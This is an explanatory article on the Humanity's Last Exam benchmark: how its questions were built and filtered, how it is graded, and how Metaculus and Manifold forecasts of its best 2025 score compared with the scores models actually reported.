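# Metaculus forecasts of the best score on Humanity's Last Exam

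## The exam and the forecasting site

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public test of 2,500 academic questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in January 2025, when the best models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. On 18 March 2025 Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy, opened a question on the best result any AI would reach on the full exam before 2026. Models had improved quickly on earlier academic tests, and in February OpenAI had reported a jump on HLE with its deep-research agent, a system that searches and reads the web over many rounds before it answers. Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, suggested in Fortune (2025) that even that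 jump could come to look tiny if later models improved on HLE as fast as weaker ones had on earlier tests.

### How the organisers built the exam

By 2024 the leading models scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, a broad academic test that had once been difficult, so it was little use for telling them apart. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a new test made of specialists' questions that the models of the day could not answer. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

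Each question had to be original, have one short answer that specialists would accept, and be hard to answer with a quick web search. Contributors also had to supply a worked solution. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

Before a contributor could submit, the organisers' system ran the question past several leading models. For questions with an image these were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic; for text-only questions the system added two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct model, since a model may simply guess well. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got through. (An attempt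 is not quite the same as a question. Where a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.)

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor refine it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the project's later article in *Nature* by CAIS, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, puts the number of candidates between the two rounds at 6,000. The organisers drew the public set and a smaller private set from these candidates. They hold back the private set to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions.

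Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so with material this specialised, many answers must have gone unchecked. Wrong answer keys later became the subject of a serious dispute. After the release, the organisers continued to correct the exam through a bounty programme for error reports, checking each report themselves and consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also recruited students at leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They then looked for questions that a model failed on its own but answered correctly with a search tool, reviewed these by hand, and removed the easily searchable ones. Phan and colleagues found that leading models scored about the same after the removals. The public set reached its final size of 2,500 questions in April 2025, shortly after the Metaculus question opened.

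Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the exam, biology and medicine 11, computer science and AI 10, physics 9, the humanities and social sciences 9, chemistry 7, engineering 4, and other subjects 9. A model that improves by ten points in mathematics alone therefore gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds less than one. About 14 per cent of the questions need an image. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24 per cent of the exam, and the other 76 per cent require a short exact answer.

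One ecology question concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The model has to say how many paired tendons this bone supports, and answering correctly takes knowledge of the anatomy more than reasoning. Many of the mathematics problems instead require a long derivation, so "expert-level" covers at least two different abilities in this exam.

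### Grading and the first scores

Every model gets the same instructions to explain its answer, state it, and give a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges whether the stated answer matches the answer key. It must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer, but it should accept small numerical differences and equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction. This makes grading thousands of answers quick and cheap, but a correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong.

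The confidence figures are used to calculate a second measure, the calibration error. A well-calibrated model that claims 50 per cent confidence on a group of answers should be right on about half of them. The calculation sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps as a root mean square (square them, average, take the root), which gives large gaps more weight. A model that claimed 90 per cent confidence on every question and got 3 per cent right would have a calibration error of 87 points. If a model leaves out its confidence, the judge records 100 per cent, which raises the error of any model that tends to omit it.

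Phan and colleagues reported the following first results. All of these models are long out of date. The last column shows which of them were part of the filter.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | In the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | No |
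| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only subset) | 8.5 | 73 | No |
| o3-mini, high setting (text-only subset) | 13.4 | 80 | No |

The four highest scores all belong to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The calibration errors arguably reflect worse on the models than the scores do. GPT-4o answered 97 in 100 questions incorrectly and typically reported very high confidence in its answers.

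### What the filter does to a score

The accuracy column needs more careful reading because the organisers admitted only questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 had already failed, except that one of the four could guess a multiple-choice question correctly. If models always gave the same answer to the same question, these four would have scored zero on the exact-answer questions. They scored slightly above zero because their answers vary between runs.

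Suppose a model always solves 20 per cent of the questions that experts submit, solves another 10 per cent on three tries out of ten, and never solves the remaining 70 per cent. Its true accuracy on all the submitted questions is 23 per cent. Discarding every question it gets right on one try removes all the questions it always solves and three-tenths of those it sometimes solves, leaving 77 of every 100. The model can solve only seven of those, each on three tries out of ten, so on a second attempt the same model scores 2.1 out of 77, or 2.7 per cent.

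Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed the model check, which suggests that at least one model found the answer in roughly four out of five cases. The University of Sydney (2026) attributed the gap between HLE's first scores and the 90 per cent that chatbots achieve on popular tests to this filtering. If all the multiple-choice questions had exactly five options, a program that guessed at random on those and left the rest blank could expect to score almost 5 per cent, more than the first four models in the table did.

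Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress. They still present the scores as a sign of a significant gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but the scores are a poor measure of its size because the selection rule pushed them towards zero.

The exam's filter removed questions that certain existing models could answer, but not those that only a newer model could answer. A new model can therefore score somewhat higher than the filter models just by having different strengths, which makes progress harder to measure. This advantage was probably small for models of similar ability, because the questions were hard for that whole generation. Grok 2, from the company xAI, was not in the filter and still scored only 3.0 per cent. On text-only questions, o3-mini scored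 18.6 per cent in mathematics and 5.2 per cent in the humanities, and such an uneven gain seems to fit better reasoning more than absence from the filter. There is therefore some reason to doubt that a rise from 3 to 8 per cent on HLE reflects real progress, but much less reason to doubt a rise from 8 to 25 per cent.

Chance in the choice of questions adds a further, smaller uncertainty. Treat the 2,500 questions as a random sample from a much larger stock of similar ones, and let a model answer 25 per cent correctly. The 95% margin is then

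1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The consortium prints margins of this size beside its scores: 25.3 ± 1.7 for OpenAI's later model GPT-5, and 2.7 ± 0.6 for GPT-4o, since the margin shrinks as the score nears zero. A lead of one point between two models near 25 per cent thus means very little. The margin takes no account of faulty answer keys, mistakes by the judge, or differences in how a developer ran the test. It was also a minor worry for a forecaster in March 2025, who could hardly have hoped to place the year's best score to within two points.

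### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

A Metaculus forecaster enters a single probability on a yes-or-no question, but the answer to the HLE question is a number, so the forecaster draws a curve over the possible scores. Metaculus explained in *Me-calculus* (2016), the post that introduced such questions, that each user has a fixed amount of probability to spread over the possible values. A more confident forecaster concentrates it in a narrower range. According to Metaculus, a user can build the curve from up to five bell-shaped pieces with different weights, so someone who expected either a modest year or a breakthrough could put one peak at 30 per cent and another at 70. The range may have closed ends or open ones, which let users put some probability on results beyond it. Closed ends suit an exam score, which must fall between 0 and 100.

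The site merges these curves into the community prediction. It reports the median, which has half the probability on each side, and the 25% and 75% points, which enclose the middle half (the interquartile range). Users may revise their forecasts until the question closes, and recent forecasts count for more. A forecast's weight is proportional to e^√n, where n is its rank among the standing forecasts from oldest to newest, so among nine forecasters the newest has about seven times the weight of the oldest. Metaculus excludes forecasts by bots by default, but a question can be set to include them. It also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

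When the answer is known, each forecaster receives a score based on the height of their curve at the true value. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the rule for a range with closed ends, in the version that compares a forecast with pure ignorance:

Baseline score = 100 × ln(density at the outcome) ÷ 2

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the density is scaled so that a flat forecast has a height of 1 everywhere. A flat forecast therefore scores zero, because ln(1) = 0.

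Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer a question that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Ana spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 60, a fifth of the range, so her curve has a height of 5. Ben spreads his evenly between 20 and 70, half of the range, so his has a height of 2. If the answer turns out to be 45, Ana scores about +80 and Ben about +35. If it turns out to be 30, Ben again scores about +35. Ana gave that value no probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every curve, so she scores about −230.

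The harsh penalty gives forecasters a reason to report their doubts. Suppose Ana privately thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the result will fall outside her range. If she submits the narrow forecast anyway, her expected score is about 49 points. If she instead spreads that 10 per cent over the rest of the scale, where she believes it belongs, her expected score is about 57. The logarithmic rule is "proper", which means that forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

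Timing also affects the score, because Metaculus averages it over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. On a question open from March to December, a forecaster who waited until autumn to make a good forecast would score zero for the earlier months. The site also calculates a Peer score, which compares each forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of the others on the same question, so the Peer scores of all participants add up to zero.

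The community prediction is usually more accurate than most of the forecasters who contribute to it, because their individual errors partly cancel. Metaculus notes that the crowd loses this advantage when the whole group is biased in the same direction. The site also cautions against reading much into the score on any one question, since a good forecast can score badly by chance.

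## The forecasts made in 2025

### Predictions before the question opened

HLE's developers also made a forecast, writing in the paper that introduced the exam that a model could plausibly pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. "Plausible" could mean a chance of one in three or of three in four, and journalists interpreted the forecast differently. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reported it as a firm prediction, while eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity's Ultimate Intelligence Test* reported only that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, suspected that scores could rise that far. Hendrycks was more guarded in Scale AI's announcement of the first results, saying, "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance."

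McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, also reported Hendrycks's view that a model scoring above 50 per cent would be a match for people at answering such questions. The same article quotes a note from 10 February by Frank Downing of ARK Invest, written just after OpenAI's deep-research agent had raised the best score from about 9 per cent to 26.6. Downing thought the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months". A test is saturated when scores are too near the maximum to separate good models from better ones, so Downing was allowing for a score of something like 90 per cent by February 2026.

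### The Metaculus forecast

The question that opened on 18 March asked for "the best score by an AI on the full Humanity's Last Exam" before 2026. Forecasting was to close on 31 December, and the question was due to be resolved (officially settled) the next day. It appears to be the only question about the exam that Metaculus ran in 2025.

The word "Full" in the title implies all the questions, including those with images. The title doesn't specify whether a model may use tools or whose measurement of the score counts. Saved copies of the page include neither the resolution criteria nor the text of the 15 comments, so the forecasters' reasons have to come from other sources.

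The forecast is better documented, since Metaculus shows it both on the question's own page and beside related questions. These include *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), about competition mathematics problems, and *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025), about machine-learning research tasks. The snapshots have no reliable dates, so the rows below are ordered by number of forecasters.

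| Forecasters | Median (%) | Middle half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.6 | 50.6–75.1 |
| 24 | 55.4 | not shown |
| 24 | 49.3 | 43.5–57.4 |
| 54 | 51.9 | 40.1–62.5 |
| 60 | 50.1 | 39.0–61.1 |

The median forecast among the first 14 forecasters was 38 points above the deep-research agent's score. Only a quarter of their combined probability lay below 50.6 per cent, so they gave roughly a three-in-four chance that some AI would pass 50 per cent within the year. By the time 60 people had taken part, that chance had fallen to about even.

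Nearly all of this fall came as the number of forecasters grew from 14 to 24. The two snapshots with 24 forecasters differ by six points although nobody joined between them, so some of the 24 must have revised or withdrawn their forecasts. A few people could move the combined forecast a long way because the site gives recent forecasts more weight. The newest four of 14 forecasts carry more than half of the total weight, and even among 60, the newest nine carry about half.

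After that the median barely moved. The HLE forecast stood at 51.9, with 54 forecasters, when Metaculus already listed the MATH question as closed. That question closed on 29 June, so in the second half of the year forecasters still expected a score of about 50.

The range hardly narrowed overall either. It was 24.5 points wide with 14 forecasters, shrank to 14 points, and then widened to 22 points with 60 forecasters. A wide range can mean that each forecaster is unsure or that confident forecasters disagree, and the combined figures do not distinguish the two. Someone who knew nothing and spread their probability evenly from 0 to 100 would also have had a median of 50, but their middle half would have run from 25 to 75, more than twice as wide as the crowd's. The crowd still gave a one-in-four chance to a score below 39 and the same chance to a score above 61.

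Sixty forecasters is a small number for a Metaculus question. *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, which covers a set of very hard mathematics problems, drew 293. Forecasters on the site had also overestimated progress on a test before. elifland (2022), in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, asked what the best result would be by January 2025 on part of QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The community forecast was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. One miss is weak evidence, but it was recent when the HLE question opened, and the forecast was 11 points too high on a test that had been in use for years.

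### The Manifold markets

On Manifold, another forecasting site, users bet play money on questions that anyone may write, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Two of its markets covered the best HLE score of 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* offered bets on whether the score would pass various thresholds. *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* split the scale into bands of ten points, and adding up the bands' probabilities gives comparable figures. The months are approximate.

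| Market | Time in 2025 | Traders | Above 50% | Above 75% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | May | 55 | 55% | 18% | 6% |
| Thresholds | December | 108 | 11% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Bands | May | 66 | 37% | – | 4% |
| Bands | August | 77 | 57% | – | 4% |

In May the threshold market had an expected score of 53.8, close to where the Metaculus median settled. Forecasts in the band market were lower at about the same time. Its most likely band was 30 to 40 per cent, and its probability of a score above 50 was 37 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the threshold market. Both markets were to resolve mainly from the same leaderboard, so a trader could have profited on average by betting on a score above 50 in the band market and against it in the threshold market. Each market had fewer than 70 participants, and apparently too few of them made these bets to close the gap.

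By August the band market had risen from a low start to 57 per cent, while the Metaculus forecast had come down from a high one. Both groups now thought a score above 50 per cent was roughly as likely as not. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers had named 50 per cent in January and Hendrycks had attached a meaning to it, so people on both sites may have anchored on that figure.

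The markets on the highest scores had even fewer traders. In early April, 11 traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* gave an 18 per cent chance of reaching 85 before 2026. Later that month, the market had 12 traders and the chance was 26 per cent. In May, the threshold market showed only an 18 per cent chance of passing 75. A score cannot pass 85 without passing 75, so the April traders were either more optimistic or too few to set a sensible price. In Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, five traders gave a 3 per cent chance for the same date. Downing's forecast of saturation thus had some support, but only from a few people.

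By about December, when little time remained, Manifold put the chance of a score above 50 at only 11 per cent.

### Reasons for a high or a low forecast

One argument for a high score was that the best result had nearly tripled with a single release in February 2025. Another was that models had improved quickly on older tests. When Hendrycks released the MATH problems in 2021, the best model solved fewer than 10 per cent of them. He recalled in Scale AI's announcement that few people had expected scores above 90 per cent only three years later.

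That history allows a rough forecast. Scores tend to rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100, so it is easier to work with the odds of a right answer, meaning the share right divided by the share wrong. On MATH the odds rose from about 1/9 to about 9 in three years, an 81-fold increase, or about 4.3-fold a year. The deep-research agent's score of 26.6 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.36. Eleven months at the pace of MATH would multiply those odds by 3.8, to 1.38, which corresponds to a score of about 58 per cent.

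A median forecast in the fifties or low sixties was reasonable given past progress. Saturation within 12 months was a much stronger claim, because going from 26.6 to 90 per cent means multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 25, and two full years of progress at the pace seen on the MATH benchmark would multiply them by only 19.

MATH may have been a poor guide, though, because its problems reward reasoning, which the new models of 2025 were getting better at, while much of HLE depends on obscure facts. One trader in the band market on Manifold wondered whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would do much better than GPT-4o if the exam turned out to be "knowledge heavy", but thought it probably would. Another called the market's average of 53.6 "quite high" because the gains from training larger models seemed to be running out. A third wrote that "anything 30+ is honestly scary territory"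 and that such a score would make them reconsider their beliefs about AI in general. By August the market's probability of a score of 30 or more was about 92 per cent.

A search tool can make up for missing knowledge, which is presumably why the deep-research agent did so well. But the organisers were trying to reduce that advantage. According to Scale AI, their clean-up cut the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500, and removing the searchable ones in April hurt an agent like OpenAI's more than it hurt a model working from memory. The February score of 26.6 per cent came from the older version of the exam, so it was a slightly inflated starting point.

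Images were a smaller obstacle. If a model solved 55 per cent of the text questions and only 30 per cent of the 14 per cent that need an image, its overall score would be

0.86 × 55 + 0.14 × 30 = 51.5,

a loss of three and a half points. The larger risk for a high forecast was that a developer might test its best system on the text-only subset and never publish a score for the full exam.

Faulty answer keys also lower the score a good model can reach. The bounty programme for reporting errors ended on 21 March, three days after the Metaculus question opened, and forecasters could not know how many mistakes it had missed. Users on Metaculus's FrontierMath question gave a probable error rate of 10 per cent as one reason for a lower forecast. If HLE had the same rate, the model in the example above would drop from 51.5 to about 46. Together, the two problems could decide whether the score passed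 50, though neither would matter much to someone choosing between 30 and 60 per cent.

### Which scores would count

The biggest difference between high and low forecasts may have been which scores forecasters expected to count. Both of the main Manifold markets named Scale AI's leaderboard as their source. Both also allowed other reliable sources, but the band market did so only if the leaderboard fell out of date. On 10 April the top score in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) was 18.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next best was 9.2 per cent. OpenAI's two-month-old score of 26.6 per cent was not listed.

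Traders seem to have been unsure whether OpenAI's result counted. In May the threshold market on Manifold still gave a score above 25 per cent a 93 per cent chance, though the result would already have settled the question if it counted. Any extrapolation also depends heavily on the starting score. At the pace of progress on MATH, the leaderboard's 18.8 per cent in April leads to about 40 per cent by the end of the year, while the deep-research agent's score leads to 58 per cent, 18 points higher.

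The rules on tools were just as loose. When a trader in Manifold's band market asked whether models that searched the web were eligible, another answered that an AI with tools is still an AI. A third asked about an AI that could chat live with human experts. Everyone agreed that this should not count, but one trader thought web access was on the same spectrum, since it relies more on what people have written and less on what the model knows. The market's written criteria did not settle the question. Manifold's market on a score of 95 per cent came closest to a rule. Its criteria required the AI to work without "external assistance" or existing sets of solutions, which would arguably exclude a search engine.

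Traders also worried about cheating. Anyone can download the public questions, so a company could train a model on the answers, and one trader joked about doing this before the end of the year. The organisers might detect such a model with their private questions, but nobody in the discussion was sure whether its score would then be removed or kept with a critical footnote. The market's creator eventually rewrote the criteria to rely on a consensus of reliable sources instead of the creator's own judgement about which models should count.

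Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a real-money market with 292 traders on whether any version of GPT-5 would score above 40 per cent by 31 October. This market had a stricter rule. Only the official leaderboard could settle it, so OpenAI announcing a score above 40 per cent would not have been enough.

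## The scores of 2025 and the outcome of the question

GPT-5, the model in that real-money market, has at least four published scores on HLE. Without tools, it scored 24.8 per cent in OpenAI's test and 25.3 in Scale AI's. With tools, it scored 35.2 in OpenAI's test. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, tested it with tools on the text-only subset and got 41.7, the only one of these four scores above the market's threshold of 40. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* lists all of them except Scale AI's in its notes.

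### Record scores from January to December

Most of the year's records come from launch announcements: OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's results for the full set, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 37.5 per cent comes from Scale AI's leaderboard, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026).

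| Date (2025) | System | Score (%) | Questions | Tools | Attempts | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | o1 | 9.1 | Full | No | One | Listed by OpenAI |
| 2 February | OpenAI deep research | 26.6 | Full, older version | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI |
| April | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8 | Full | No | One | Scale AI |
| 20 June | Kimi-Researcher | 26.9 | Not stated | Yes | One | Moonshot AI |
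| 9 July | Grok 4 | 25.4 | Full | No | One | xAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | Full | Yes | Several combined | xAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | 50.7 | Text-only | Yes | Several combined | xAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (top of leaderboard) | 25.3 | Full | No | One | Scale AI |
| November | Kimi K2 Thinking | 44.9 | Probably text-only | Yes | One | Moonshot AI |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | Full | No | One | Scale AI |
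| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | Full | Yes | Not stated | Google DeepMind |
| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0 | Full | No | Several combined | Google |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | Full | No | Not stated | OpenAI |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0 | Full | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI |

Without tools, the best score rose from about 9 to 41.0 per cent. With tools, the best score on the full set rose from 26.6 to 50.0 per cent, and a single release in July accounted for about three-quarters of that rise. The models also became somewhat less overconfident. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam, the top model in August had a calibration error of 50 points, compared with 89 for GPT-4o.

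In July xAI called Grok 4 Heavy "the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam". That score was on the text-only subset, and the system scored 44.4 per cent on the full set. Among the leading laboratories, OpenAI seems to have been the first to report 50 per cent on the full set, in December. (OpenAI's announcement does not mention a subset, but Google DeepMind lists the matching scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking under the full set.) DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4 per cent as a score without tools, but xAI's own full-set chart is labelled "with Python and Internet tools".

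Image questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7 on the text-only questions and its 44.4 on the full exam. Text-only questions make up about 86 per cent of the exam, so a score of 50.7 on them contributes 43.6 points to the full score. Grok 4 Heavy would then have reached 44.4 by solving only about 6 per cent of the image questions. The ordinary Grok 4 scored 41.0 on the text and 38.6 overall, which implies that it solved about 24 per cent of them. The stronger system was probably not that much worse with images, so xAI may well have tested it differently on the two sets. Moonshot AI's figure for GPT-5 on the text questions, 41.7, would contribute 35.9 points even if GPT-5 failed every image question, but OpenAI's full score for it was only 35.2. A difference of a few points between two laboratories' figures can therefore come from the test set-up alone.

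### More computation for each question

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computation to produce. A reasoning model writes many thousands of tokens before it answers, so it can try a method, check the result and start again. Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2 Thinking up to 96,000 reasoning tokens per question in tests without tools.

Developers train this ability by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct ones. Because a program must be able to check the answers, developers first used the method mainly for mathematics and code. For Grok 4, xAI added training problems from many more subjects and used more than ten times as much computation as before. HLE's questions each have one short answer and closely resemble such problems, so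 it isn't surprising that this training raised the scores.

By OpenAI's figures, o3-mini scored 10.5 per cent on the text-only subset at the medium reasoning setting and 13.0 per cent at the high one. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference shows the effect of thinking longer. That gain is modest next to the year's total, so most of the progress must have come from better models and from tools.

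A developer can also use computation to run several attempts at once. Kimi K2 Thinking has a "heavy" mode that runs eight attempts in parallel and combines them into one answer. Grok 4 Heavy also uses several agents, and scored 5.8 points higher than Grok 4 with tools. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* attributes the system's results to exploring several hypotheses in parallel. Deep Think scored 3.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

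Moonshot AI's results for Kimi-Researcher show how much there is to gain. The agent scored 26.9 per cent in one attempt, but on 40.2 per cent of the questions at least one of four attempts was right. The higher number is not an exam score, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to pick. It is the most that a perfect method of choosing among the four could achieve. If every question had the same 26.9 per cent chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would include a right answer on

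1 − (1 − 0.269)⁴ ≈ 0.71,

or 71 per cent of the questions. The actual figure is far lower because the agent fails on mostly the same questions each time. More attempts help with questions that a system sometimes solves, and do little for the many that it can't solve at all.

### How a deep-research agent works

Moonshot AI describes its agent, Kimi-Researcher, as a loop. The model starts with the question and a description of its tools. It writes out some reasoning, then searches the web, opens a page in a text browser, runs code, or finishes. After a search, for example, the surrounding program adds the reasoning and the results to the record, which the model uses to choose its next action. On average, Kimi-Researcher takes 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses.

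To answer the question about the small bone in a hummingbird's tail, an agent might first search for the tail muscle and the bird together. If it found a general work on bird anatomy that named the muscle but did not count the tendons, it could take a more exact term from that work, search again, and open two or three specialist papers. If one of them described another family of birds, the agent would have to go back and try a different one. Once it found the right passage, it would compare the description with the wording of the question and give a number. OpenAI trained its own agent to plan and backtrack this way, and a run takes 5 to 30 minutes.

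In long runs, the pages soon exceed the amount of text the model can take in. According to Moonshot AI, a simple agent can reach this limit within ten rounds. Kimi-Researcher keeps the important information and discards documents it no longer needs, which lets it continue for more than 50 rounds.

The training also discourages wandering. If a run of T steps ends in a correct answer with reward r, then step i receives

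r × γ^(T − i),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the first step of a correct ten-step run receives 63 per cent of the full reward, and the first step of a correct twenty-step run only 38 per cent. The model therefore learns to prefer openings that lead quickly to an answer. Moonshot AI reports that the agent's HLE score rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

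Search still helps a lot, even though the organisers had removed the easily searchable questions. They had looked for those with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models, which would probably have failed questions that take a long chain of searches, so such questions would have stayed in the exam. An agent can also look up a theorem or a physical constant and then work out the answer by reasoning or with code. This presumably explains why mathematics was among the subjects where OpenAI's agent gained most over o1, along with chemistry and the humanities and social sciences.

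Some of the gain may come from leaked answers. Moonshot AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, because it could leak the exam's answers. With the site open, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3 per cent instead of 44.9. That difference of 6.4 points is larger than many of the gaps between rival models, so any score with web access depends partly on which sites the developer blocks. OpenAI had also blocked several websites after finding leaked answers to GAIA, a test of real-world questions.

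### The size of the tool effect

Several models have scores both with and without tools, all reported by developers or leaderboards. DeepLearning.AI's article lists both scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21 | 24.9 | about 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 |
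| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7 | 42.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | 50.0 | 13.4 |

In the second half of 2025, tools typically raised a model's score by 8 to 17 points. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Thinking, the score rose by less than a point without tools and by 7.5 points with them, so OpenAI seems to have improved mainly the model's use of tools. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the score rose by 8.8 points without tools but only 2.8 with them. Many of the questions that GPT-5.2 newly solved without tools were probably ones that GPT-5.1 could already solve by searching, so adding the gains from a better model to the gains from tools would count some questions twice.

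### How close the Metaculus forecast came

The saved copies of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) all predate the resolution, so there is no official result to compare with the forecast. The title could reasonably refer to any of three scores. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 37.5 per cent without tools. The best full-set scores from a leading laboratory were 41.0 per cent without tools and 50.0 per cent with them.

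| Reading | Result (%) | Error of first median, 64.6 | Error of last median, 50.1 | Inside the last middle half, 39.0–61.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaderboard, no tools | 37.5 | 27.1 too high | 12.6 too high | No |
| Laboratory figure, no tools | 41.0 | 23.6 too high | 9.1 too high | Yes |
| Laboratory figure, with tools | 50.0 | 14.6 too high | 0.1 too high | Yes |

The forecast of the 60 participants was almost exactly right if scores achieved with tools count, but nearly 13 points too high if only the official leaderboard counts. In the latter case, the result fell just below the forecast's middle half, but even a well-calibrated forecast should miss its middle half on half of all questions. The early forecast from 14 participants was less accurate whichever score counts, since its middle half began at 50.6 per cent, above all three candidate scores.

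CAIS also runs its own dashboard. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives the dashboard's top score in early February as 38.3 per cent, again for Gemini 3 Pro. Using that figure instead of Scale AI's would reduce the last median's error to 11.8 points, but the result would still fall outside the middle half.

The two snapshots also differ in their estimated Baseline scores, where a flat forecast scores zero. If the crowd's curve was roughly bell-shaped, with the median and middle half of the 60-forecaster snapshot, it would score about +45 for a result of 50.0, +37 for 41.0 and +30 for 37.5. The first snapshot, with 14 forecasters, would score about +25 for 50.0, close to zero for 41.0, and −15 for 37.5. On the leaderboard reading, a flat forecast would therefore have scored better than the first snapshot.

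The question's wording supports counting the score with tools, since it specifies only the best score "by an AI". OpenAI's February record had also used tools, so forecasters had good reason to think such scores would count. But a developer's score for its own product is weaker evidence than an outside measurement, and whoever settled the question may have preferred the leaderboard for that reason.

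The same choice decided which band was right in Manifold's market on the best score of the year. Scale AI's 37.5 falls in the band from 30 to 40 per cent, which traders gave a 13 per cent chance in August. OpenAI's 50.0 is on the boundary between two bands, and the market's rules put it in the higher one, from 50 to 60 per cent, which traders gave a 22 per cent chance. If OpenAI ran the exam once on all 2,500 questions, a rounded score of 50.0 means that GPT-5.2 Pro answered 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 of them correctly.

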